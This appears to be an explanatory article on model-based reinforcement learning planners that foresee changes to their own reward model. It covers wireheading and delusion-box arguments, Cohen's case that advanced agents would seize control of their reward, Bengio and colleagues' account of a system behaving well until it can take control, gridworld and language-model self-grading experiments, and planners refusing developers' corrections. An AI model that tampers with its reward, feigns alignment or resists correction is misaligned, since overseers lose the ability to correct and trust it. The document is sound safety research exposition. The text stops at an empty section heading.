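# Model-Based Planners That Predict Changes to Their Own Learned Reward Model

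## How a planning agent scores futures in which its scoring has changed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical score called reward. A model-based reinforcement learning agent also learns to predict the results of its actions. It simulates several courses of action, scores each predicted future, and starts on the course with the highest score. In many such agents, a learned reward model does the scoring and keeps changing as new data arrive. Some predicted futures may therefore include a change to the reward model itself, because the agent tampered with it, its developers corrected it, or routine training shifted it.

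Researchers in AI safety disagree about whether an agent that predicts a change to its scoring will seek the change, resist it, or plan as though nothing had happened. Much of the disagreement comes down to which version of the scoring component the planner applies to events after the change, and whose behaviour it assumes from then on.

### Reward, value and planning

A robot sorts parcels in a warehouse. At each time step, the warehouse is in some *state* (where the robot and the parcels are). The robot takes an *action*, the warehouse moves to a new state, and the robot receives a *reward*, such as one point for each parcel that lands in the right bin. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, this setup is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model in the field.

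The agent's task is to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. If the agent receives the same reward r at every step forever, the return is r/(1 − γ), which is 10r when γ = 0.9. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives a second interpretation of γ, in which the interaction is assumed to have a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. Under this interpretation, an agent with γ = 0.9 plans as if the interaction will last about ten steps on average.

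A *value function* gives the expected return from a state, or from taking a certain action in that state, in which case it is usually written Q. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that reward measures immediate performance while value measures long-run performance, and that an effective agent chooses by value. A robot on its way to fetch a parcel receives no reward at that moment, but its state has a high value.

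Many agents learn only values or policies, by trial and error. A model-based agent also learns a *world model*, which predicts what follows from an action, and usually a model of the reward. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) uses "ground-truth" only for the actual transition and reward functions and gives the network's approximations their own symbols. The *reward function* is the rule that turns states of the world into the numbers the designers want the agent to maximise. The *reward model* is a learned function that predicts or supplies reward, and its parameters are stored in a computer's memory, where something can change them.

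A planner with these parts typically looks a fixed number of steps ahead, n, and lets the value function stand in for everything after that:

$$\text{score of a plan} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i R_\psi(s_i, a_i) + \gamma^n V_\theta(s_n)$$

Here R is the reward model with parameters ψ, and V is the value function with parameters θ. Together they make up the planner's *evaluator*. If reward is constant, the last term, which contains V, makes up a share γⁿ of the total, or 59 per cent for a five-step plan with γ = 0.9. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, build a score of this kind with Q in place of V. They fit the reward model by regression on the rewards the agent has observed.

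After it finds the best plan, the agent usually takes only the first action, then plans again from the new state using whatever evaluator it has by then. If the evaluator has changed, the agent may never carry out the rest of the old plan.

### What can change

Three things can change for the warehouse robot: the reward signal it receives from outside, the parameters of its reward model, and the data used to train those parameters.

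Suppose a camera counts the parcels in the bins and a small program converts the count into points. If the robot puts a photograph of full bins in front of the camera, the outside signal rises but the parameters ψ do not change. If the robot finds a way to write to its own memory, it can change ψ directly without touching the camera. It can also change ψ indirectly by avoiding the aisle where a supervisor gives low marks. Its training data then contain fewer low marks, and the next round of training adjusts ψ to fit those data.

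A bug can be enough to give an agent direct access to the parameters. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves as strings such as "Knight F3" and receives a reward for legal moves and wins. Because of a flaw in the interface, a certain string resets the agent's own scoring function so that it always returns 1. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar bug in some versions of Super Mario, which lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. A capable agent could use it to set the score.

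The usual terms also come from the 2021 paper. *Reward-function tampering* means improperly influencing the reward function or the feedback that trains it, as when the agent rewrites the counting program or steers the supervisor's marks. *Input tampering* means improperly influencing the information that the reward function receives about the world, as with the photograph in front of the camera. An extreme form of input tampering is the delusion box, a device in the environment that lets an agent choose its own observations. The definitions need the word "improperly" because an MDP by itself does not distinguish legitimate corrections from illegitimate ones. The designers have to add the conditions they were counting on, for instance that the agent does not avoid the people who correct it.

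The three kinds of change affect one another after a delay. A false signal enters the training data, and training on those data then alters the parameters. In the system of Opryshko and colleagues, the unit of change is a single *transition*, a record of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Once a transition enters the store of past experience, later training may use it to update both the reward model and the value function. An agent can thus change its own evaluator just by gathering experience, without any special ability to modify its code.

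Researchers differ on whether a learning update counts as self-modification. Everitt and colleagues (2016) treat an ordinary learning algorithm as one fixed policy that maps whole histories to actions. The agent's behaviour can change as its history grows, but only a departure from that policy counts as self-modification. Opryshko and colleagues instead treat every learning update as a candidate modification. A result about self-modification in the 2016 sense therefore does not automatically apply to an agent whose evaluator changes during training.

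### A gauge or a goal

A reward model can play two quite different roles, and people who argue about tampering often have different ones in mind.

The reward model may be an *estimate* of an outside signal. The planner then aims for the signal itself and uses the reward model to predict it. Better parameters make the predictions more accurate but don't change the signal. Such a planner gains nothing by forcing its reward model to output 1, because the signal would stay the same and the planner would lose its means of predicting it. It does, however, have reason to alter the signal. If the training data include a few episodes with the photograph in front of the camera, an accurate reward model will predict high reward for putting it there again.

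The reward model may instead be the *objective*. The planner then maximises the model's output for a predicted future, and the outside signal matters, if at all, only as evidence from which the model learned. Changing the model's parameters now changes the agent's goal. The photograph no longer helps, provided the reward model scores parcels in bins and the world model correctly predicts that no parcels have moved.

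*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) compares the two designs. The standard agent uses what it has learned to increase the observed reward, and corrupting that reward is sometimes the easiest way to do so. The alternative agent treats observed reward as evidence about a true reward and tries to maximize the true reward. The paper does not present this as a complete solution, since an agent without enough data cannot work out what the true reward is. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) similarly use the reward signal to teach the agent a utility function. (A utility function assigns scores to outcomes or whole histories; using reward as the goal is a special case.) They still have to constrain the agent's actions to remove the incentive to short-circuit the signal.

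Theoretical work on idealised agents first studied those that maximise an external signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the standard formulation covers only these agents, and extends it to agents with other utility functions. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, had already sorted agents by where their reward comes from: a function that programmers write in advance, a human who gives reward from outside, or a function that the agent learns by interacting with people. An argument that holds for one of these types can easily fail for another.

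In practical systems, the same reward model can serve as both an estimate and an objective. Opryshko and colleagues fit their reward model to observed rewards, which makes it an estimate. Within the same training step, they freeze it and use it as the objective to judge whether the agent should learn from a new transition.

Training an agent on a reward function also doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that function when deployed, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out. According to the paper, we still need a theory that predicts what such an agent effectively maximises. The definitions below assume that the evaluator is the agent's objective.

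### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic planners

In the 2016 model of Everitt and colleagues, every action has two parts. One part acts on the world, and the other picks the agent's utility function for the next step. The agent can pick any utility function in the model at any time. Everitt and colleagues deliberately gave it more freedom than a real agent would have, because an agent that doesn't change its utility function even with this much freedom should also leave it unchanged with less. The utility function u, with values between 0 and 1, corresponds to the reward model. The agent sums utility over an infinite future, so it needs no separate value estimate at the end of the plan.

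Here $u_t$ is the utility function the agent has now, at time $t$, and $h_k$ is everything that has happened in the world up to and including step $k$. The record $h_k$ leaves out the agent's changes to itself, on the assumption that neither utilities nor predictions about the world depend on those changes (*modification independence*). The agent can then score an action in three ways.

A **hedonistic planner** scores each future moment with the evaluator it will have at that moment:

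$$Q^{\text{he}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\right]$$

An **ignorant planner** uses its present evaluator throughout and plans as if its future behaviour would not change:

$$Q^{\text{ig}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right]$$

A **realistic planner** also uses its present evaluator, but foresees how a changed evaluator would change what it does:

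$$Q^{\text{re}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right]$$

The formulas differ only in the subscript on u and in the expectation, which is the average over possible futures. The subscript on u is k + 1 for the hedonistic planner, which uses a later evaluator, and t for the others, which use the present one. When the expectation has the subscript "ig", the policy under evaluation chooses every later action, however the agent has modified itself. When it has "re", each later action comes from the policy the agent will have by then.

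| Planner | Whose evaluator scores the future? | Whose behaviour does the plan assume? | Name in the 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The later one | Either; the result is the same | None; the "standard RL agent" is closest |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present policy's | TI-ignoring (closely related) |
| Realistic | The present one | The later, changed policy's | TI-considering |

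The "either" in the hedonistic row comes from a remark by Everitt and colleagues. Their formula uses the unchanged policy, but their conclusion, that such an agent will rewrite its utility function to always return the maximum value, also holds if the agent correctly foresees its later behaviour.

"TI" stands for time-inconsistency, the tendency of an agent whose objective changes to undo its own earlier work. In the 2021 paper's example, an agent pushes rocks into a goal area and later, with a new reward function, clears them out to make room for diamonds. A TI-considering agent accounts for this tendency when it plans, while a TI-ignoring agent does not. The paper groups both under *current-RF optimization* ("RF" for reward function). At time k, the standard agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), where Θ_t is the reward function's parameters at the later time t. A current-RF agent maximises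 the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), with the parameters fixed at their values at time k. Those parameters may belong to a program outside the agent, whereas the 2016 utility function is part of the agent, but the calculation is the same.

Everitt and colleagues list "realistic" as an earlier name for TI-considering, but they do not list "ignorant" for TI-ignoring. The ignorant planner of 2016 mainly illustrated the design mistake of assuming that actions can never reach the agent itself, whereas someone might choose the TI-ignoring design of 2021 on purpose. The name "ignorant" is also misleading because it depends on which future the planner counts, whatever else its world model contains. As the 2016 paper mentions, an agent could have a world model that predicts its own modification perfectly and still choose actions by the ignorant formula.

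### An example with numbers

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a constant score per step adds up to ten times its value. The warehouse robot can keep sorting parcels, which its present evaluator scores at 0.6 a step, or it can alter the evaluator to output 1 at every step, whatever happens. Since every action would then get the same score, the altered robot would idle, which the present evaluator scores at 0.1 a step. The alteration carries no penalty, and the sums start from the first step after the choice.

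Leaving the evaluator alone is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to all three planners. They differ over the alternative.

- The hedonistic planner scores the altered future with the altered evaluator, which gives 1 × 10 = 10. It compares 10 with 6 and alters.
- The realistic planner foresees the idling and scores it with the present evaluator, which gives 0.1 × 10 = 1. It compares 1 with 6 and refuses.
- The ignorant planner assumes that it will go on sorting parcels in either case. It expects 6 both ways and is indifferent.

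If the ignorant planner happens to alter its evaluator, its forecast is wrong, because it expected 6 and gets 1 by the standard it was using. The hedonistic planner correctly predicts that it will receive a stream of ones, although the evaluator it started with would also score its result as 1. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by that starting evaluator, assuming that it captures what the designers want.

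A small difference in effort is enough to end the ignorant planner's indifference. Suppose the route past the switch that alters the evaluator is slightly shorter and saves effort worth 0.05. The ignorant planner now scores that route at 6.05 and the other at 6, so it takes the shorter route and alters its evaluator on the way. If the route past the switch were slightly longer instead, the planner would avoid it. The realistic planner scores the shorter route at 1.05 and the other at 6, so it takes the longer one.

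The discount factor does not affect any of these choices if the alteration is immediate, because it multiplies every steady stream equally. It can matter if the hedonistic planner must first spend several steps without reward to reach the switch, because the prize of 10 is then multiplied by 0.9 for each step. After four steps the prize is worth 6.56, which is still more than sorting parcels is worth. After five it is worth 5.90, which is less, so the planner keeps sorting parcels.

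A realistic planner still accepts some changes. If a new evaluator would lead to behaviour that the present one scores at 0.7, perhaps because the new version computes faster, the planner compares 7 with 6 and accepts the change. The 2016 paper allows for such harmless and useful rewrites, and its theorem on value preservation concerns changes that would make later actions worse by the present standard.

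Suppose the developers discover that the robot has been sorting parcels into the wrong bins, and they offer a corrected evaluator. The current evaluator scores the corrected behaviour at 0.1 a step. The realistic planner therefore expects a total of 1 with the correction and 6 without it, and refuses the correction for the same reason it refused the tampering. The hedonistic planner may also refuse, because if the corrected evaluator never outputs more than 0.5, the new future is worth at most 5. Only the ignorant planner is indifferent, since it expects 6 whether or not the developers make the correction.

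## The view that planners will alter the source of their reward

Some researchers expect a sufficiently capable planner to take control of whatever produces its reward. If doing so yields the maximum reward at every step, no legitimate way of doing the task can score higher. A planner can do this without malfunctioning if its world model is good enough to include the machinery that produces the reward. Researchers often call the behaviour *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains compulsively stimulated themselves.

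A planner could get the maximum reward by feeding false inputs to an unchanged evaluator or by changing the evaluator itself. The two cases rest on different arguments, which apply to different planners.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studied false inputs. It started from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans optimally over all of them. No computer could run AIXI, but it shows what a planner would do if its learning and foresight were unlimited.

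Ring and Orseau split the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, where the task is, and a delusion box that sits between the inner environment and the agent's senses. Each time step then goes as follows:

1. The agent sends out an action with two parts, an ordinary action $a^e_t$ for the inner environment and a small program $d_t$ for the box.
2. The inner environment responds to the ordinary action with an observation $o^e_t$.
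3. The box runs the program on that observation and passes the result, $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$, to the agent.

At the start, the program copies each observation unchanged. The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to assign the box's existence whatever probability their argument requires. They then ask what four agents with different utility functions would do.

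The *reinforcement-learning agent* receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and maximises the sum over a fixed number of future steps. It programs the box to replace the reward with 1. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay the full reward of 1. The first quantity is larger when

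$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

An agent that earns 0.6 a step, like the warehouse robot, will therefore use the box by the time it is 71 per cent sure the box exists.

The *goal-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 only once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the value of success. It programs the box to show the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If faking success takes three steps and real success takes ten, the fake is worth 128 times as much, so the agent will use the box even if the probability it assigns to the box existing is just over 1 in 128.

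The *prediction-seeking agent* scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to output something easy to predict, so it no longer receives the less predictable observations from the inner environment.

The *knowledge-seeking agent* tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. A box that shows the agent the output of its own program hides the inner environment, so the agent learns nothing about it. The knowledge-seeking agent is the only one of the four agents that avoids constant use of the box.

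The reinforcement-learning agent needs to falsify only the reward and can still see everything else, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations and can no longer see the environment.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" backed by "arguments" because not all of them are rigorous theorems. For the first two agents, they derive the inequalities in a few lines from their assumptions. Their argument for the prediction-seeking agent is looser and depends on how many errors the agent would make while learning. Their statement about the knowledge-seeking agent covers an ideal version that already knows its true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. Bill Hibbard later proposed a different remedy, defining the agent's utility over a learned model of the outside world instead of over its observations.

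### Adding mortality

So far the agent risks nothing by using the box, because nothing can happen to the agent itself. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's program inside the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. An outside computer still runs whatever program is there.

For comparison, they define a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 while its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. They then consider a case with only two possible programs, the reinforcement-learning agent and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. An optimal agent keeps the reward at 1 while the original program is running, and the reward drops to 0 if the simpleton replaces it. The reward therefore always equals the survival agent's utility. Since both agents also look equally far ahead, they choose the same actions.

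The proof applies only to an optimal agent that knows its environment and can turn into just one other program. Ring and Orseau argue informally that the point is more general, and that real reinforcement-learning agents with access to a delusion box could behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances".

Mortality has less clear-cut effects on the other agents. A goal-seeking agent needs true observations to avoid danger and false ones to fake success, so it may first seek safety "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating with the environment". A knowledge-seeking agent also protects its program, because a damaged agent can't learn intelligently, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal.

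Survival agents can also be timid. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever it takes a certain action. After some experience of this, the survival agent never takes that action again, so it will never find out if the action later becomes harmless.

### Changing the evaluator instead of the input

A delusion box changes an agent's inputs but leaves its utility function fixed. Everitt and colleagues considered the reverse case and proved that it is optimal for a hedonistic planner to set its own utility to 1 everywhere (Theorem 14).

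Let u′ be the utility function that returns 1 for every history, and let π′ be the policy that selects u′ at every step, together with any action in the world. In the hedonistic planner's score, the term for each future step k is $\gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)$. No utility function in the model can exceed 1, so each term is at most $\gamma^{k-t}$. For the value of any policy π, this gives

$$V^{\text{he},\pi} \le \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

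Under π′, every $u_{k+1}$ is u′, so every term reaches its upper limit and the total is 1/(1 − γ). No policy can do better, which proves the theorem. The proof holds whatever actions π′ takes in the world, so π′ is optimal whether the robot sorts parcels or idles.

The theorem doesn't establish that π′ is the only optimal policy, since a planner whose present utility function already returned 1 at every step would gain nothing from a rewrite. It also doesn't establish much about what the agent does afterwards. According to Everitt and colleagues, in the worst case the agent cares only about surviving to keep receiving its inflated scores, and in a milder case it is indifferent to being shut down. They leave open which of these would happen. Ring and Orseau's survival result doesn't settle the question, because it relies on the reward falling to 0 when the agent loses its program, and the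 output of a function that returns 1 for everything need not fall when that happens.

The two arguments also apply to different planners. Suppose the chess-playing agent's utility function simply returns the reward the agent receives. A realistic planner with this utility function will not replace it with a constant 1, for the same reason that the realistic warehouse robot did not alter its evaluator. But the planner may well take control of the utility function's input by altering the chess program so that it gives reward without a win. Everitt and colleagues point out that their safety result for realistic planners does not rule this out.

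Later work proves similar results for tampering with an outside reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) assumes that a "rewire" action can fix every future reward at a level above anything the agent could earn legitimately. An optimal agent then chooses to rewire. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) assumes that a manipulating action is available in every state and always yields a reward of 1, while task actions yield at most a lower amount, $r_{\text{task}}$, per step. An agent that takes even one task action then loses at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ in reward, whatever its discount factor.

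These proofs are sound, but their conclusions depend almost entirely on their assumptions. Each assumes that a tampering action exists and keeps yielding reward. An optimal policy takes that action whether or not a real planner could have learned about it.

### How a planner could learn where its reward comes from

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. They argue that the agent can never distinguish the reward from what the reward represents.

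In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer gives it to the agent as reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. In the *distal* model, reward equals the number on the box, while in the *proximal* model, it equals the number the camera reads. Both models fit the data perfectly as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

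The agent can test the distal and proximal models by holding a sheet of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. No experiment of this kind can refute the proximal model, because the reward always depends on what the camera sees. After the test, the best way to get reward is to control what the camera sees.

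The magic box is accurate by definition, so the designers have made no mistake in measuring what they want. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" for this behaviour because it suggests that more careful designers could have avoided the problem. Any reward has to reach the agent through some physical channel, and the agent can interfere with that channel.

The argument needs six assumptions:

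1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out thinking the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments to tell the two apart are cheap.
5. The agent's range of actions is rich enough that some plan would give it secure control of its reward, and the agent can find such a plan.
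6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker opponents, including people, in any contest it is possible to win.

The warehouse robot shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions interact. Suppose that it earns 0.6 a step by sorting parcels and is considering whether to put a photograph of full bins in front of its camera. Under the proximal model, the photograph will bring a reward of 1 a step. Under the distal model, it will bring nothing, and the robot will go back to sorting after one wasted step. Let p be the probability the robot gives to the proximal model, and suppose that nobody intervenes. With γ = 0.9, never trying the photograph is worth 6, and trying it is worth

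$$10p + 0.9 \times 6 \times (1 - p) = 10p + 5.4(1 - p)$$

The robot should try it if p is above 0.13. With γ = 0.99, a p of about 0.015 is enough, since the robot has much longer to benefit from what it learns. A robot that counts only its next reward (γ = 0) would need p to be above 0.6.

Experiments like this become more attractive the further ahead the agent looks, so Cohen expects that the argument does not apply to agents with short horizons. He expects the same for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a theory in which the program runs on a computer on planet Earth and could interfere with that computer. The proximal model adds little complexity for an agent that already has to model cameras and computers to do its job.

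The last two assumptions make the trick dangerous. If the agent only held up a piece of paper, people would notice and switch it off, and it would stop collecting reward. According to Cohen, a long-horizon agent would instead seek enough power to secure its reward, then keep using resources to reduce the remaining risk from one in a million to one in ten million. Those resources would include energy that people need to grow food. Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder, a technology news site, that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

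Cohen's agent resembles a realistic planner more than a hedonistic one in that it would avoid damaging its own reasoning. When his interviewers suggested that the agent might edit its own code, Cohen answered that people could still shut it down if it did only that, and that an agent would give a low score to any edit that forced it to discard a hypothesis that might be true.

The assumptions are stronger than they first appear. Cohen designed an agent that violates the second, an extremely pessimistic planner that avoids novel actions. Designers could try to make the fifth false by sealing the agent in a room with its operator and having it care only about rewards it receives before the door opens. Cohen thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will probably produce agents that satisfy the assumptions unless designers make a special effort, but the thought experiment can't establish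 this forecast about engineering.

### From training on reward to pursuing it

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues restate the argument as it applies to AI systems that learn from human feedback. They compare such a system to a bear cub that performs tricks for fish. The training works while the cub is small, but a grown grizzly can take the fish from the trainer's hand and then has no reason to do the tricks.

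In a computer, the reward is a number stored at some location in memory, whether people give feedback directly or a program computes it, and training adjusts the system to make future numbers higher. A system that models this process may reinterpret its past rewards. Each time it satisfied a request, a high value appeared in that location, so writing a high value there directly would have earned the same reward. Bengio and colleagues call this a kind of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system behaves as intended during training but has learned a different goal. Unusually, they also call it the only correct way to generalise, because it explains every past reward and predicts more reward than satisfying requests could earn.

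They add that such a system would have reason to wait, because people would shut it down if they discovered the tampering early. It would therefore behave well until it had a workable plan to take control, so good behaviour before that point would be weak evidence about its goals.

Bengio and colleagues cite Cohen's 2022 paper to support the claim that tampering is optimal, and they describe the paper's assumptions as "mild". That seems too generous, because the argument fails for chess programs and short-sighted agents. They also say that a trained agent keeps trying to maximise the rewards it anticipates, even if no rewards arrive after training, and this is the step that most needs testing.

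During training, several aims can produce the same behaviour. A robot that aims to put parcels in bins, one that aims for a high count from the camera and one that aims for a high number in memory will all sort parcels while someone is watching. All three receive identical rewards, so trainers can't tell from the rewards which aim training has produced. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe an agent that earned reward only for collecting a coin in a video game. When the experimenters moved the coin away from its usual place at the end of the level, the agent ignored it and ran to the end anyway. It had learned a goal other than the coin or the reward. Alex Turner and others have objected more generally that training with reward need not produce an agent that pursues reward.

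Cohen replies that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games can do well only if it treats some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing. He argues that the agent can then interfere with that observation, whatever we call it. He also doubts that an agent could collect far more reward than any human without trying to.

Cohen's interviewers brought up evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants without making most of us care about that directly. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and acts only through real lives. Few of our ancestors encountered sperm banks, so evolution has not adapted us to them, but a training algorithm with a world model could test a policy in imagined situations of that kind and correct it in advance.

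The first reply is persuasive for agents that keep learning their goal while they work, but less so for one that learned a single fixed task and no longer receives reward. Cohen accepts that a strong enough initial bias towards the distal model would produce an agent whose only goal is to win at chess.

A planner with an explicit reward model partly avoids this dispute, because its program selects whichever plan the reward model scores highest. It remains uncertain how the reward model will score a future that contains tampering when its training data contain no such futures. As with the photograph of full bins, the score depends on whether the reward model has learned to score the camera's count or the parcels themselves. Tampering with memory requires more of the planner's models than using the photograph does, because they must represent the memory location and connect it to reward.

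### Gridworld experiments with AIXI-like planners

When Majha, Sarkar and Zagami wrote *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (2019), they knew of only one earlier experimental demonstration of wireheading, a demo in the simulator AIXIjs. They reproduced the demo and extended it. AIXIjs approximates AIXI with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones.

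Their agent moved around a square grid, between 7 and 20 tiles on a side, in search of a reward dispenser. It knew the layout in advance except for the dispenser's location. Each move carried a small penalty, and bumping into a wall carried a large one. A blue tile offered a way to tamper, in one of four versions:

- The tile replaced the reward signal with the largest possible number.
- The tile replaced the reward function, so that every state produced the maximum reward.
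- The tile replaced the agent's observations, so that it seemed to have gold all around it.
- The tile replaced the function that produces observations, so that every location appeared to contain gold.

The last two versions benefit a planner only if its reward depends on what it observes. If the reward depended directly on the state of the world, the planner would gain nothing by falsifying its observations.

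The agents tampered in all four versions. Those with a short planning horizon sometimes missed the opportunity, but those with a long enough horizon tampered consistently. The paper gives no success rates, so readers can't tell how sharply tampering increased with the horizon.

This is direct evidence about planners, since the agents chose the tile by simulating what would follow. It is also an easy case. The maximum reward was about 10¹⁶, far more than a dispenser could give, so even a small chance of reaching the tile had a high expected reward. The agents also knew the layout of the grid, so they didn't have to work out from experience that their reward came through a channel they could tamper with, which is the hard part of Cohen's argument. AIXI also maximises the reward it will actually receive, whatever function produces that reward at the time. The second version therefore shows what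 a standard agent does when it can replace its reward function, but not what a realistic planner would do on the same grid.

### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting looked for wireheading in two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. The summaries were scored on a standard measure of word overlap with reference summaries.

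Each task had three conditions. In the *Control* condition, reward equalled the true score. In the *Honest* condition, the model also graded its own answer, but its grade had no effect on the reward. In the *Selfgrade* condition, the model's grade was the reward. The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

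In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 in the Control condition. Africa and Ting measured *grade inflation*, the average grade minus the average accuracy. Under Selfgrade, it reached about 0.92 for summaries but only about 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that when a task is ambiguous, a guaranteed top grade looks more attractive early in training than an uncertain reward for good work. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can exploit the grading without abandoning the task.

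Even in the Honest condition, the models overrated their summaries by about 0.55. Control over the reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation, and ordinary overconfidence accounts for the rest. On arithmetic and film reviews, inflation in the Honest condition was close to zero or negative.

The study is only indirect evidence about planners because Africa and Ting trained the models with REINFORCE, a *model-free* method, which doesn't learn to predict the results of actions. REINFORCE makes an output more likely if its reward was above the recent average and less likely if it was below. When a model happened to give itself a high grade, it received a high reward, so training made high grades more common. The model didn't need to foresee that a high grade would bring a high reward, or to compare that result with the result of grading honestly.

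A planner could behave differently in the same setting. It might inflate its grade on the first attempt, before any reward had reinforced doing so. Or, if its evaluator scored the quality of the summary, it might predict the inflated reward and still not inflate its grade. The models in the experiment also had no reward function to tamper with, because the experimenters had defined reward as the model's own grade. A model that always gave itself full marks was doing what the training rule rewarded.

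## The view that planners will protect the values they now have

The realistic warehouse robot refused to alter its evaluator because it used its present evaluator to score a future in which it would sit idle. Researchers developed this reasoning between 2003 and 2016, and some concluded that almost any capable planner will protect the goals it already has. That is good if the goals are right, but a problem if people later need to correct them.

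### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter reward-function tampering, according to the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), he designed a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that defines its goal.

The machine starts with two routines. One interacts with the environment and could be any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs from axioms describing the hardware, the machine's initial code, what it may assume about the environment, and its utility function (typically the expected sum of future rewards). This second routine generates candidate rewrites of the code and tries to prove that running each one now would bring more utility than leaving the code alone. If it finds a proof, the machine runs that rewrite.

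If the code is left alone, the search continues, so a valid proof has to show that the rewrite is better than waiting for whatever the search would find later. The proof also has to cover every further rewrite that this one would lead to, which is Schmidhuber's answer to the worry that a harmless first change could make destructive ones possible.

The utility function has no special protection, so the machine may replace it, but only after proving that the replacement is better by the old function's standard. A replacement that always returns 1 fails this test if adopting it would make the machine stop earning the rewards that the old function counts. Because the test requires proof, the machine also has to pass up some real improvements.

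### Omohundro's argument

In *The basic AI drives*, Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems would come to protect their goals even if nobody programmed them to. He expected almost all such systems to protect their utility functions from modification and their utility measurements from corruption. He called these tendencies "drives" because they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

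Omohundro's argument starts from the premise that a system that improves itself needs a way to tell which changes are improvements. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), from his website, gives the example of a chess program that should also play checkers. The program has to decide how much each game matters before it acts, and a utility function settles this by giving every outcome a number. The system can then score a proposed change to the utility function like any other event. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a robot whose utility function values only chess resists an attempt to add checkers to it, because the robot would then play less chess.

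A system that protects its values will still accept a new goal if it expects that refusing would be even worse for its current goal. A very poor system might take payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In both cases the system decides using its present utility function, so payment or threats can get it to change its goals.

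Omohundro's argument is informal and assumes that the system can predict how its changed self would behave and that it judges this behaviour by its present goal. The hedonistic planner violates the second assumption, so the drive to protect present values is less universal than Omohundro suggested.

### The first proofs

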